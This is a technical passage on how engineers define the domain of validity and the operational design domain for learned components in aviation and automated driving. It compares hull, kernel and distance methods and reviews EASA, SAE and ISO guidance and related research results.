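The simplest region is a box, which includes an input if each variable lies between its lowest and highest values in the training data. A box does not account for relationships between variables. If the training data contain only slow aircraft at low altitude and fast aircraft at high altitude, the box also includes fast aircraft at low altitude.

The convex hull is the smallest region that contains all the data and every straight line between any two of the region's points. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the data. It is tighter than the box because it cuts off the empty corners, but it can still contain large gaps. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of data arranged in a circle, whose hull includes the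 entire empty middle.

Distance-based methods can exclude gaps in the training data from the region of validity if they measure distance to the nearest training points instead of to the centre of the data. The developer then has to choose a distance measure, a number of neighbours and a cut-off. A single cut-off works poorly when the data are dense in some places and sparse in others, so *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain* (Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues, 2013) gives each training point its own cut-off.

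A kernel density estimate puts a small bump, the kernel, on every training point and adds the bumps up. The region of validity is all inputs where the total exceeds some level. It can have holes or fall into separate pieces, and one stray training point adds little to it. The region depends heavily on the width of the bumps, since narrow ones leave gaps between neighbouring points and wide ones fill in real holes.

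One-class classifiers learn a boundary from acceptable examples alone. A one-class support vector machine encloses most of the training points and leaves out a small share, whose size the developer sets. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that take only a few splits to separate from the rest.

All of these methods look only at the inputs, so their link with the model's errors has to come from an experiment. Schultz and colleagues ran one on models that predict properties of materials, such as the strength of steels. They scored each new point by

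d = 1 − (density at the point) / (highest density at any training point)

The score is 0 where the training data are densest and 1 beyond the reach of every bump. Testing it required knowing which points were truly in the domain, and the paper acknowledges that no unique definition exists. One of its definitions counts a point as in the domain if the model's error there is smaller than the typical error from always predicting the average.

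Density separated good from bad predictions almost perfectly for groups of points with similar scores, for most of the datasets and models, but it did less well for single points. With one type of model for steel strength, 49% of the points were in the domain, and the best cut-off accepted practically every point. The result for single points is the relevant one because a safety function has to act on one input at a time. The standard is also lenient, since a distance estimator that only does better than always giving the average distance would be useless for braking.

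*Odor-Sight* (2026) is a neural network that predicts the activity of odour molecules. Of 420 test compounds, 380 fell inside its region of validity. The network was wrong on 9.2% of those and on 15% of the 40 outside. The difference could be chance, because the second figure comes from only six errors, and the network was right about the other 34 compounds outside the region. How well novelty predicted errors depended on the layer where the developers measured it. A novelty score from the third layer gave some warning of errors, at 0.738 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the same signal from the final pooled layer scored 0.51.

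### Why new photographs fall outside the hull

Engineers often hear that a model should interpolate and not extrapolate. Under one common definition, a model interpolates when the new input lies in the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolates otherwise. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) show in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull.

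A point is outside the hull if it lies further out in some direction than every training point. A line has only two directions, but a space with thousands of dimensions has so many that a new point almost always lies further out than the data in one of them. The corners of a d-dimensional cube are an extreme case, because none of the 2^d corners lies in the hull of the others. A model trained on all but one of them must still extrapolate to the last. Balestriero and colleagues cite several theorems and conclude that the training set must grow exponentially with the number of dimensions to keep new points inside the hull.

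The amount of data needed doesn't fall when the data vary in only a few ways. In one experiment, all the data lay on a single curve, so one number was enough to locate each point. The amount needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve.

They also tested real pictures, including about a million training photographs and 100,000 test photographs from ImageNet. A pretrained network turned each photograph into 512 numbers, and they kept a random few of these. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test photographs lay in the hull of the training set. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and to 1% with 30. The photographs themselves have far more than 30 dimensions.

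If interpolation means being inside the hull, engineers following the rule would therefore reject nearly every photograph, including all those that a good classifier labels correctly. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull does not indicate how well a model generalises. Their test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, so they lay inside the support even though they were outside the hull. The rule's caution about unfamiliar inputs can still be right, but the hull does not measure whether an input is unfamiliar.

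A box has the opposite problem with images, because it excludes almost nothing. Among a million varied photographs, almost every pixel will be fully dark in one and fully bright in another. A box built from each pixel's minimum and maximum therefore covers nearly everything the input format allows, including static.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that the hull should be drawn in a different space. He trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs the data from them, on the activity in the last hidden layer of image classifiers. Most test images lay inside the training set's hull in the compressed space, but he found that being inside it did not seem to be the relevant criterion. The two sides disagree about whether networks interpolate, but agree that the hull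 is a poor test of whether to trust a network.

Two-dimensional plots of data can also mislead. When Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to plot the corners of high-dimensional cubes in two dimensions, many corners appeared in the middle of the cloud. An engineer who sees a new input surrounded by training data on such a plot cannot conclude that it is surrounded in the original space.

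### An ODD built from kernels

When a system has only a few measured inputs, new points can fall inside the hull, and the main problem is that parts of the hull contain no data. Experts usually write an operational design domain early in development. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead derive one afterwards from records of operating conditions. Each record is a list of numbers, such as an altitude and a time.

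They first set some of the acceptable records aside for calibration and merge repeats among the rest, because thousands of copies of one condition would otherwise distort the region. Each remaining record xᵢ becomes an anchor with a local affinity, which measures how close a new condition x is to it:

aᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ²)

The affinity is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the widths σᵢₖ, which come from the data. In dense regions, a width can reach √(ln N) times the median gap between neighbouring records, where N is the number of anchors. Isolated records get much narrower kernels.

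The second step combines the local affinities into one:

a(x) = 1 − Πᵢ(1 − aᵢ(x))

If the aᵢ were probabilities of independent events, this would be the probability that at least one of them happens. Two anchors with affinities of 0.5 each give 0.75, and the result can never exceed 1. However, a condition can score quite high without being close to any record, because small contributions add up. For example, a thousand anchors with affinities of 0.001 each give 0.63.

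The procedure then uses the known bad points, which are conditions labelled as outside the ODD. It finds the bad point with the highest combined affinity, takes the anchor that contributes most to that affinity, and shrinks that anchor's kernel by a fixed factor. It repeats this until every known bad point has a combined affinity below a chosen limit, such as 0.01. Christensen and colleagues prove that the loop always ends.

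The last step sets the threshold ζ above which a condition counts as inside. The developer chooses what share of acceptable conditions the region may wrongly exclude, say 10%, and computes the affinity of every record in the calibration set. With 999 such records, the threshold is the 100th lowest value. This method, a form of conformal prediction, guarantees that a future acceptable record falls below the threshold at most 10% of the time if it is exchangeable with the calibration records. The guarantee does not limit how many unacceptable conditions the region includes.

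### The results for VerticalCAS

Christensen and colleagues applied the method to 622,110 recorded states of VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system described earlier. To see how it handles a hole, they excluded all states in which the intruder is within 300 ft vertically and at most 8 seconds from its closest approach. They then counted how many held-out points from this excluded region each method wrongly accepted:

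| Method | Excluded points wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | 54.7% |
| Kernel-based ODD | 4.2% |
| Kernel-based ODD with known bad points | 0.55% |

The hull does badly because the hole is surrounded by encounters with the intruder well above and well below, and a convex region has to include the points between them. The kernels follow the data and exclude most of the hole.

The lowest figure depends on having labelled examples from the hole, and for VerticalCAS the hole has a two-line definition that ordinary code could check without error. The step would be more useful where engineers have examples of bad conditions but no rule for them, though it would then apply only at the points they have. Christensen and colleagues say that the step is not guaranteed to exclude unsafe regions missing from the examples, and that it should complement exclusions written by experts.

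The region is also much smaller than the known ODD. The test used a million points, half spread over slightly enlarged parameter ranges and half scattered around the anchors. More than 99% of the points inside the region belonged to the known ODD. But the region contained only 63% of the known ODD's points at the lowest threshold, and 59% at the threshold calibrated for a 10% budget. For the horizontal counterpart of the system, the figure at the calibrated threshold was 46%.

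The method's guarantee that it will exclude at most 10% of acceptable conditions applies to future records from the same source. It rejected 41% of them in this test because the test points came from all over the ODD, including large parts that the recorded states do not cover. More records of the same kind would not help much, since the region still accepted 63% at the lowest threshold with only 5,000 anchors instead of 622,110.

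Whether such rejections are a fault depends on why the records are missing. If aircraft cannot fly in some combination of conditions, rejecting it loses little. If the combination is possible but rare, rejecting it is cautious because engineers have the least evidence about such situations, but the system still needs a way to handle them when they occur.

On synthetic shapes with known boundaries, the kernel-based ODD was not the most accurate method. Christensen and colleagues measured how well each method ranks inside points above outside ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Each method had 1,000 anchors:

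| Method | Ring | Two discs | Banana | Five-dimensional region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-based ODD | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Isolation forest | 0.918 | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.675 |
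| Convex hull | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

A Gaussian mixture, which describes the density with a few large bell-shaped pieces, did better on all four shapes. Christensen and colleagues argue for their method because it gives the same region whatever the order of the records, and because an assessor can follow how it produces that region. They do not claim that it estimates density better.

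The five-dimensional column also shows how quickly the task gets harder as dimensions are added. At a threshold of 0.5, the kernel-based region wrongly accepted 86% of the outside points, because many small affinities add up and only thresholds very close to 1 are informative. Calibration on held-out data largely fixed this, and the calibrated regions excluded at least 93.6% of outside points in tests. Images have far more than five dimensions.

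### Dense data and safe operation

The main limit, as Christensen and colleagues state, is that the region shows "where operational data are dense, not which operating conditions are safe". It includes dangerous conditions that occur often in the records and excludes harmless ones that nobody recorded. In the terms used above, the method estimates the support S, not the region of acceptable error R.

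The gap is wide because the region is computed without using the model. Two networks for the same aircraft would get the same region from the same records, even if one gave the wrong advisory half the time. Schultz and colleagues partly avoid this by choosing their cut-off from measured errors, but they need to know the right answers for many test points.

In the same work, Christensen and colleagues prove that the volume on which the computed region and the true one differ shrinks to zero as the number of anchors grows. The proof has a similar limit, because it assumes that the anchors are independent and spread uniformly over the true region. Aircraft in service do not encounter operating conditions this way, and the VerticalCAS records left more than a third of the known ODD uncovered. The test data in the experiments came from the same processes as the anchors, and Christensen and colleagues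 did not test what happens when conditions change after development or when records have wrong labels. They recommend treating the computed region as one piece of evidence within a safety case.

Replacing the written ODD with a region computed from data creates a further difficulty. Engineers normally compare their data with the ODD to notice what is missing. If the ODD comes from those same data, the two will mostly agree, and a winter that nobody recorded will be missing from both. A computed region is therefore more useful alongside an expert's description, where a disagreement between the two can point to missing records or to a condition the expert forgot.

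### Whether a learned detector needs an ODD of its own

Neural networks can also learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs and can work directly on images. Christensen and colleagues leave them out of their comparison. They argue that a learned detector would itself have to be trained and assured, and that it would need another ODD in a design process built around safety. A second learned detector used to check the first would then need a third, and so on.

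The argument has force because a learned detector is likely to fail on the inputs it is meant to catch, which are by definition unlike its training data. Hein and colleagues found that ReLU classifiers can become more certain far from the training data, and this applies to ReLU detectors too. By contrast, the formula for the kernel-based region implies that, with 622,110 anchors and the calibrated threshold, the region never includes a condition further than about 19 median gaps from the nearest record. This bound holds for every input, so the formula needs no domain of validity of its own to judge closeness to the records correctly.

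Learned detectors can still be useful. Engineers can measure a detector's errors on labelled examples, and a detector that catches most unfamiliar inputs may reduce risk even if nobody can say exactly where it works. But the argument does mean that engineers cannot treat the detector as the final step in the search for a domain.

The kernel method avoids the regress only because its inputs are a few quantities, such as altitude and time, with meaningful differences. For camera images, distance between pixel values means very little, since shifting a street scene sideways by a few pixels can change more values than removing a distant pedestrian. Developers usually get a better distance from a neural network's internal values, as in *Odor-Sight* and Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments. But then the region depends on a learned model again, and two very different scenes may produce nearly the same values.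 The alternative is to measure the conditions around the camera with other instruments, such as a rain sensor or a satellite positioning receiver, and define the domain by those conditions.

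## Operational design domains as a written substitute

Engineers already set limits for automated vehicles by writing an operational design domain (ODD), a description of the surrounding conditions in which the vehicle should be able to drive itself. Aviation has since adopted the idea for individual learned components, where the description also determines which data developers must collect.

### What an ODD contains

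The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, SAE International's standard on driving automation. Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, quotes it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". These can include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, or the required presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road features.

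Later standards provide taxonomies, or ordered lists of the conditions a developer should consider. The best known are PAS 1883 (2020), from the British Standards Institution (BSI), and the international ISO 34503 (2023). The ISO taxonomy has three branches: scenery, such as junctions and lanes; environmental conditions, such as wind, rain and fog; and dynamic elements, such as other vehicles.

Developers usually fill in these taxonomies in ordinary language, which software cannot check. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, therefore rewrote the ISO taxonomy in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuration files. Their template sets what a developer may enter, and each ODD is a filled-in copy. Part of the lane description in their example, an ODD for Sweden, looks like this:

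| Entry | What the template permits | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lane width | 2.7 to 3.2 m | 2.8 m |
| Direction of travel | right-hand or left-hand, with no default | right-hand |
| Speed limit | 0 to 30 | 15 |
| Lane markings | yes or no for each of clear, blurred, temporary and none | clear only |
| Lane type | yes or no for each of traffic, bus, tram, cycle and other lanes | traffic lane only |

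If a developer enters a lane width of 3.5 m, the software rejects it. It also rejects an ODD with no direction of travel, because that entry has no default value and a person has to choose the direction.

An ODD can also contain relations between parameters. For example, Skoglund and colleagues cite a rule that lanes must be wider than 2.6 m if the ODD includes trucks. An ODD made only of ranges has the same weakness as a box drawn around training data.

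Their ODD is restrictive, meaning it includes only what someone has listed. A permissive ODD includes everything except what someone has excluded. The choice matters most for things nobody thought of. If the developers forgot about people on horseback, a street with a rider in it lies outside a restrictive ODD but inside a permissive one.

### From the vehicle to the learned component

A driving ODD applies to the whole vehicle. If it includes light rain, the vehicle has to drive safely in light rain, and the engineers can use any mix of cameras, radar, maps and lower speeds to achieve this. For a conventional component, they derive written requirements from the ODD and write a program to meet them. A learned component gets its behaviour from examples, so its developers have to turn "light rain" into a collection of images. They need to decide how hard it may be raining, how many of the images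 should show rain, and how much water there can be on the lens.

An ODD for a component can therefore look different from one for a vehicle. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with railways, gives an example from the research programme Confiance.AI, a model used to find defects in photographs of welds. Experts limited the brightness of the image, the rotation of the part (30 degrees either way) and its displacement in the image (up to 5 mm). All three conditions describe the photograph, so a developer can sort existing photographs by them or take new ones to match.

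The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) names the two levels separately in its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). The operational domain (OD) describes the operating conditions for the whole AI-based system. The ODD describes those for an ML constituent, the part of the system that contains the learned models. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned aviation standard, defines such a constituent as a bounded set of one or more models, together with the data processing they need to run. A carmaker's ODD is therefore closer to EASA's OD than to its ODD.

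Aircraft engineers have long recorded operating conditions, but EASA says the extra level is needed because those records are less formal than AI-based systems require and not detailed enough to guide data collection and training. Under the concept paper, a company seeking approval first describes how people will use the system and defines the OD. It then lists the ODD's parameters and traces each one to an OD parameter where one exists. Some ODD parameters have no counterpart because they describe the sensor, such as camera contrast, blur from vibration, or microphone sensitivity. Finally, the company collects its data according to the ODD.

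The ranges at the two levels can differ. A company can give the constituent stricter weather limits than the system if the model does not perform well enough in bad weather. In exceptional cases, it can make a range wider than the system needs in order to improve the model's performance. The range of one parameter can also depend on the value of another.

Some parameters are harder to express as ranges. For computer vision, EASA expects developers to define some parameters, such as the weather or the time of year, by their meaning. Experts in the system and the constituent should then check that the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete. EASA's concept paper doesn't provide a method for deriving them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds the concept paper's guidance limited on this step from assumptions about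 the whole system to specifications for a constituent.

### A take-off envelope at three levels

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how the levels can diverge. Its ideas come from the committee writing the planned standard. The example uses a flight envelope, the set of combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft may fly. It expresses speed as a Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's true airspeed to the local speed of sound.

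The aircraft's OD is its envelope for all phases of flight. The engineers assign the take-off part of the OD to a subsystem that uses machine learning, and then to an ML constituent within that subsystem. The constituent's specified ODD covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 ft. The lower altitude limit is below sea level because some airfields are, such as one beside the Dead Sea.

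The specification may be wrong. Heavy aircraft, such as cargo aircraft, can often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, or they missed a requirement that will be discovered only when cargo aircraft use the system. In the second case, the ODD in operation extends to Mach 0.5.

The model inside the constituent has a smaller ODD. The developers have too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to altitudes of 0 ft and above.

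| ODD | Mach number | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Constituent, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| Constituent, as operated | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| Model | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft |

Kaakai and colleagues draw each region as a pentagon, which is the rectangle given by these ranges with one corner cut off. They exclude the corner at Mach 0 and 15,000 ft because an aircraft there would have to be standing on a runway, and no airport has a runway that high. The highest permitted altitude therefore depends on the speed, which is the kind of relation between parameters that EASA means.

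The differences between the three ODDs determine which part of the aircraft has to handle an input. At −500 ft, the constituent still has to function, but it must not pass the input to the model. Its pre-processing could send the input to a conventional program instead. Mach 0.45 is outside the constituent's specified ODD, so the surrounding subsystem has to detect this and switch to another function. Each check takes a single comparison, because altitude and Mach number are measured.

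The ranges don't determine how much data to collect from each part of the ODD. Altitudes below sea level make up 8% of the constituent's altitude range but a far smaller share of the world's take-offs. EASA's definition of an ODD therefore covers the distribution of the parameters as well as their ranges, and Kaakai and colleagues include distributions where relevant.

A full ODD would also have more than two parameters. Kaakai and colleagues call altitude and Mach number operational parameters because they describe the state of the aircraft. They add environmental parameters, such as air temperature, sand and image blur, and system health parameters, which specify whether the system must still work with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface.

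### Nominal data, outliers and novelties

Kaakai and colleagues also sort the data that a component may encounter by how they relate to its ODD. The examples here apply to the model's ODD, from sea level upwards:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | exactly one parameter at its highest or lowest permitted value | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
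| Feasible corner case | two or more parameters at such values, in a combination that belongs to the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | two or more parameters at such values, in a combination outside the ODD | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft |
| Outlier | outside the ODD, which includes the infeasible corner cases | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | inside the ODD only because of a data error | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft, at Mach 0.35 |
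| Novelty | inside the ODD only because a relevant parameter is missing from it | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

The paper's formal definition of a corner case requires only "at least one" parameter at an extreme value, so every edge case would also be a corner case. The paper's worked examples fit the stricter reading used in the table.

The category of a data point depends on whether it is classified for the model or for the constituent. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model, which works only from sea level upwards, but nominal for the constituent. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft is an outlier for the model and a feasible corner case for the constituent. A developer who reports having tested the edge cases therefore also has to specify which ODD they belong to.

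EASA instead defines an edge case as a situation in which some parameter has a rare value. Many large airports lie close to sea level, so take-offs there are an edge case for Kaakai and colleagues' model but would hardly count as one under EASA's definition. An assessor who applies EASA's definition to a test report that uses Kaakai and colleagues' could think the developers had tested rare conditions when they had tested common ones.

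An inlier here is an error that looks like a good value, although in everyday statistics the word means a point that fits the rest of the data. EASA's example is a temperature recorded in degrees Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Nothing in the ODD reveals such a mistake, because the wrong value is a permitted one. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing the input with an independent source, such as a second instrument. The speed limit in Skoglund and colleagues' lane entry is vulnerable to the same kind of error, because the file stores it as 15.0 with no unit.

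Novelties are the most serious problem for a written domain. In Kaakai and colleagues' example, the developers specified only altitude and Mach number and ignored air temperature. The speed of sound rises with the square root of absolute temperature, so the same true airspeed gives a lower Mach number in warm air. The model then gives a response that would suit a different take-off. Their shift between Mach 0.3 and 0.225 exaggerates the effect, since at 14,000 ft an extra 20 °C would lower Mach 0.300 only to about 0.289. Whatever the size of the shift, both inputs lie well inside the ODD, and no check on altitude and Mach number can detect the problem.

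This makes a missing parameter much harder to discover than a wrong range. When a cargo aircraft reaches Mach 0.45, a monitor that checks the specified limits raises an alarm that someone can investigate, but a warm day triggers no alarm if the ODD omits temperature. As Kaakai and colleagues point out, if the system could detect novelties during operation, the developers would already have included the relevant feature in the ODD, and the data would no longer be novel. A monitor may still catch some of their effects, for example if the model's output leaves its permitted range. Otherwise, protection depends on the people who choose the parameters.

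A restrictive ODD doesn't solve this problem. It can exclude horse riders by not listing them, because a street can be free of riders. But every take-off happens at some temperature, so an ODD that doesn't list temperature in practice allows all temperatures.

Kaakai and colleagues expect developers to find many of these gaps through testing, expert review and experience in service, and then to add parameters or change the ranges. Each revision creates a new version of the ODD, which the existing data and tests do not automatically cover. For example, if the new version adds temperature, developers cannot confirm that a record without a temperature reading falls within it.

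### Aviation rules in late 2026

The rules for writing such a document are still in preparation. EASA's concept paper is guidance, although the agency may refer to it in individual certification projects. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA, the draft responds to the EU's AI Act and should provide a framework for AI across aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez lists the operational domain among the subjects the draft focuses on.

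The consultation on the draft was due to close in February 2026, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. A second notice was to put the framework into effect, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) gave its date as 2026. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), an overview EASA presented to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, lists the first notice among recent publications but does not list a second.

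The list does include a new version of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, dated 3 June 2026. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic) and operations where the human user is remote or absent. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August.

The industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, has also been delayed. SAE International is developing it with EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment. A first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and that August the two bodies still aimed to publish in June 2026. The web page of EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A companion document on use cases has a target date of 30 June 2027. The first issue will cover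 only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in operation, and it will exclude the most critical functions.

The delay matters for ODDs because Kaakai and colleagues intended their data categories as reference terms for this standard. In 2023, they wrote that aviation had no standard process for developing an ODD for an ML constituent, validating it and verifying that the tests cover it.

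### Machine-readable ODDs and their data

Several groups have tried to make ODDs precise enough for software. OpenODD, a project of the Association for Standardisation of Automation and Measuring Systems (ASAM), organises an ODD much as ISO 34503 does, in a form that both people and computers can read. Other researchers whom Rabe surveys write ODDs in restricted English, with statements that include, exclude or set conditions. One extension of this approach can also express uncertainty and acceptable levels of risk.

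When an ODD is written in a formal language, software can reject contradictory entries, record who changed a limit, and check whether a proposed test lies inside the ODD. Developers must also choose exact boundaries. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which adapts the idea to farm machinery, warns against "fuzzy" ones. Two engineers can easily disagree about whether drizzle counts as light rain, but not about whether 3 mm per hour exceeds a limit of 2.5 mm per hour. However, the formal language does not help developers choose the number, and an arbitrary limit looks as precise in a configuration file as a well-founded one.

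Most of these languages describe driving situations without linking them to the data used for training. Rabe proposes a two-way link. In his scheme, an ODD is a set of scenarios, each of which combines the vehicle, the other road users and the environment. The environment can have measured limits, such as a minimum illumination of 500 lux. Logical rules remove combinations that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway at right angles.

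The developers then assign every item in the dataset to the scenarios it shows. This shows them which scenarios still need recordings and which items they can remove because they fit no scenario. When an ODD entry changes, the developers can trace which images the change affects. Rabe wants to measure whether every scenario has data, whether it has enough, and whether the data represent the ODD without bias.

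Rabe's paper is a plan for a doctoral thesis, and he has yet to do the evaluation on public driving datasets. He expects that developers will be able to discard a large part of a dataset without making the model worse. That seems plausible for images from outside the ODD, but it is not certain, because EASA allows ranges wider than the ODD where they improve a model's performance.

The link also depends on what people recorded with each image. Dario and colleagues could filter their runway images only because each came with position data. Someone with a million street photographs and no record of the weather would have to label the weather by hand or train another model to do it. If they used a model, they would also need to know which images it labels reliably.

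### Road vehicles and medical devices

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives carmakers separate guidance on learned components, according to Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles*. BSI has published a worked use case for it, in which a component recognises traffic signs within a vehicle's ODD. The developers refine the component's safety requirements, follow a safety lifecycle designed for AI and build an assurance argument from the resulting documents. The vehicle's ODD sets the context, and the component's requirements contain the detail that EASA would put into a constituent's ODD.

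Manufacturers of medical devices write a statement of intended use, which specifies the medical purpose, patients, users and setting. For example, a program might be intended to mark possible fractures in wrist X-rays of adults for emergency doctors to check. The manufacturer then analyses the risks and gathers clinical evidence for that use. If a hospital runs the program on children, whose bones have growth plates that can resemble fractures, the manufacturer's evidence does not cover that use.

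An intended use is closer to EASA's OD than to a constituent's ODD. It defines what the device is for and who may use it, but the make of X-ray machine, the exposure and the resolution need a separate specification. ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, also applies to learned components, and ISO's *Medical devices* (2025) is draft guidance on applying it to machine learning.

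### What developers gain from an ODD

A written ODD gives everyone involved the same limits. Under OpenODD, the manufacturer must supply a defined ODD, and the operator is responsible for using the system only within it. If a vehicle designed for dry roads crashes in snow, investigators can at least establish whether it was operating outside its limits. Without a written domain, the manufacturer could decide after each accident that the conditions had never been suitable.

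An ODD also gives data collectors a target that does not come from the data they already have, which is its main advantage over regions computed from operating records. It covers only conditions that someone thought to write down, but experts often know about conditions that the records do not yet include.

An ODD helps testers because they no longer have to consider every situation on every road. Skoglund and colleagues expect that it can substantially reduce physical testing. This is reasonable for a shuttle that drives slowly on a few streets, but a car that should work throughout a country needs an ODD so broad that it reduces testing much less.

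In operation, the ODD can serve as a condition for use. EASA requires developers to specify how the system will monitor the ODD of its ML constituent, detect out-of-distribution data (data unlike those from the training distribution) and record data for later analysis. Checking altitude or Mach number against the ODD resembles the input check in Python's square-root routine. For a camera, the system first needs some way to determine the conditions, and the detector may still fail on an image taken in permitted weather.

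An ODD starts as a description of the intended inputs. EASA lets developers refine it repeatedly until the model or the constituent meets its performance requirements, which can bring the ODD closer to the region of acceptable error. In the earlier x² example, a developer who measured the errors in the gap could remove the inputs between 0.255 and 0.745 from the model's ODD. Every remaining input between 0 and 1 would then have an error within the tolerance.

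The model would be no better, and the system would still receive the removed inputs, which make up 49% of the interval. Some other component would have to handle them, or the operator would have to accept a system that works on only about half of the interval. Narrowing the ODD is easy for the model's developer, so the engineers responsible for the whole system need to check what happens to the inputs it excludes. In Kaakai and colleagues' example, someone still has to design, build and test a conventional function for take-offs below sea level.

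## The gap between described conditions and actual inputs

Narrowing an ODD works when a model's errors depend on a condition the ODD specifies. In Kaakai and colleagues' example, a simple altitude check keeps the take-off model away from inputs it can't handle. A camera-based detector may fail because of a mural, a reflection in a puddle or an oddly shaped coat. ODDs rarely include such things, so a check against the ODD usually cannot exclude them.

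### The argument step by step

The argument against treating an ODD as a domain of validity has four premises:

1. People write an ODD in terms of the world, such as rain and road type.
2. The model receives an array of numbers.
3. A great many different arrays fit the same description.
4. Details missing from the description can turn a right output into a wrong one.

It follows that an input can satisfy the ODD and still lie outside the model's domain of validity.

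The last premise has to say that missing details can cause errors, not just that they can change the output. Some changes in output are correct. For example, an ODD does not specify where each pedestrian stands, but a detector's output should change when a pedestrian steps into view.

The conclusion can also be put in the notation used earlier. Let O be the set of conditions that the ODD permits, and let I(d) contain every input that the sensor could deliver under condition d. The intended inputs A are all of these sets together:

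A = ⋃ I(d), for every d in O

Burton's contract holds only if every input in every I(d) is in the region of acceptable error R. A single light-rain frame outside R violates the contract for light rain. Testing one frame for each permitted condition and getting a right answer every time shows only that each I(d) overlaps R.

### How well the premises hold

Most ODDs for vehicles describe the world in human terms. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) call the automotive ODD a relatively high-level description based on meaning. They distinguish the distribution of conditions in the ODD, such as how often it rains, from the distribution of sensor data, such as which pixel values occur. Pixel values depend on the sensor as well as the conditions, so an ageing camera can change a model's inputs while the ODD stays the same.

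The gap between described conditions and actual inputs mainly affects models that work on raw data from cameras, microphones and similar sensors. There is hardly any gap for VerticalCAS, because its ODD and its input consist of the same five quantities. Even for cameras, EASA's ODDs for learned components can include contrast and blur, which describe the image as well as the scene.

The fact that the model receives an array proves little by itself, since human eyes receive only light and yet an instruction such as "drive only on dry roads" works well enough for a human driver. Ryan and McDermid explain in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024) that a human operator understands the environment in much the same way as the designers did, and so can notice when the system has left it. Physical components don't need this understanding, because engineers build them for a stated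 range, such as a temperature range, that a simple sensor can check. A learned model has neither the shared understanding nor a range that a simple sensor can check. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that a model may group inputs differently from the people who wrote the ODD.

A great many arrays can fit one description. An ODD with 30 entries and ten possible values for each can distinguish 10^30 conditions, but a single small photograph has far more near-copies than that, all of which fit the same description. This is not a problem if the model treats those inputs alike. In the x² example, infinitely many inputs fit the description "between 0 and 0.1", and the model's error is within the tolerance for every one.

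Details that an ODD doesn't list can cause errors. Ryan and McDermid show a picture in which YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, labelled street art on a building as a bus. An ODD that permits city streets in daylight would normally include that street. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to fool a network, that makes a detector miss a stop sign. They also mention that many detection datasets lack electric scooters, so a detector would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian.

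These examples show that an input inside the ODD is not necessarily inside the domain of validity. They don't show how often such errors occur or how much harm they do. Mistaking a mural for a bus might make a car brake unnecessarily, or it might have no effect. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that wasn't trained on a certain road sign requiring drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops despite the wrong label.

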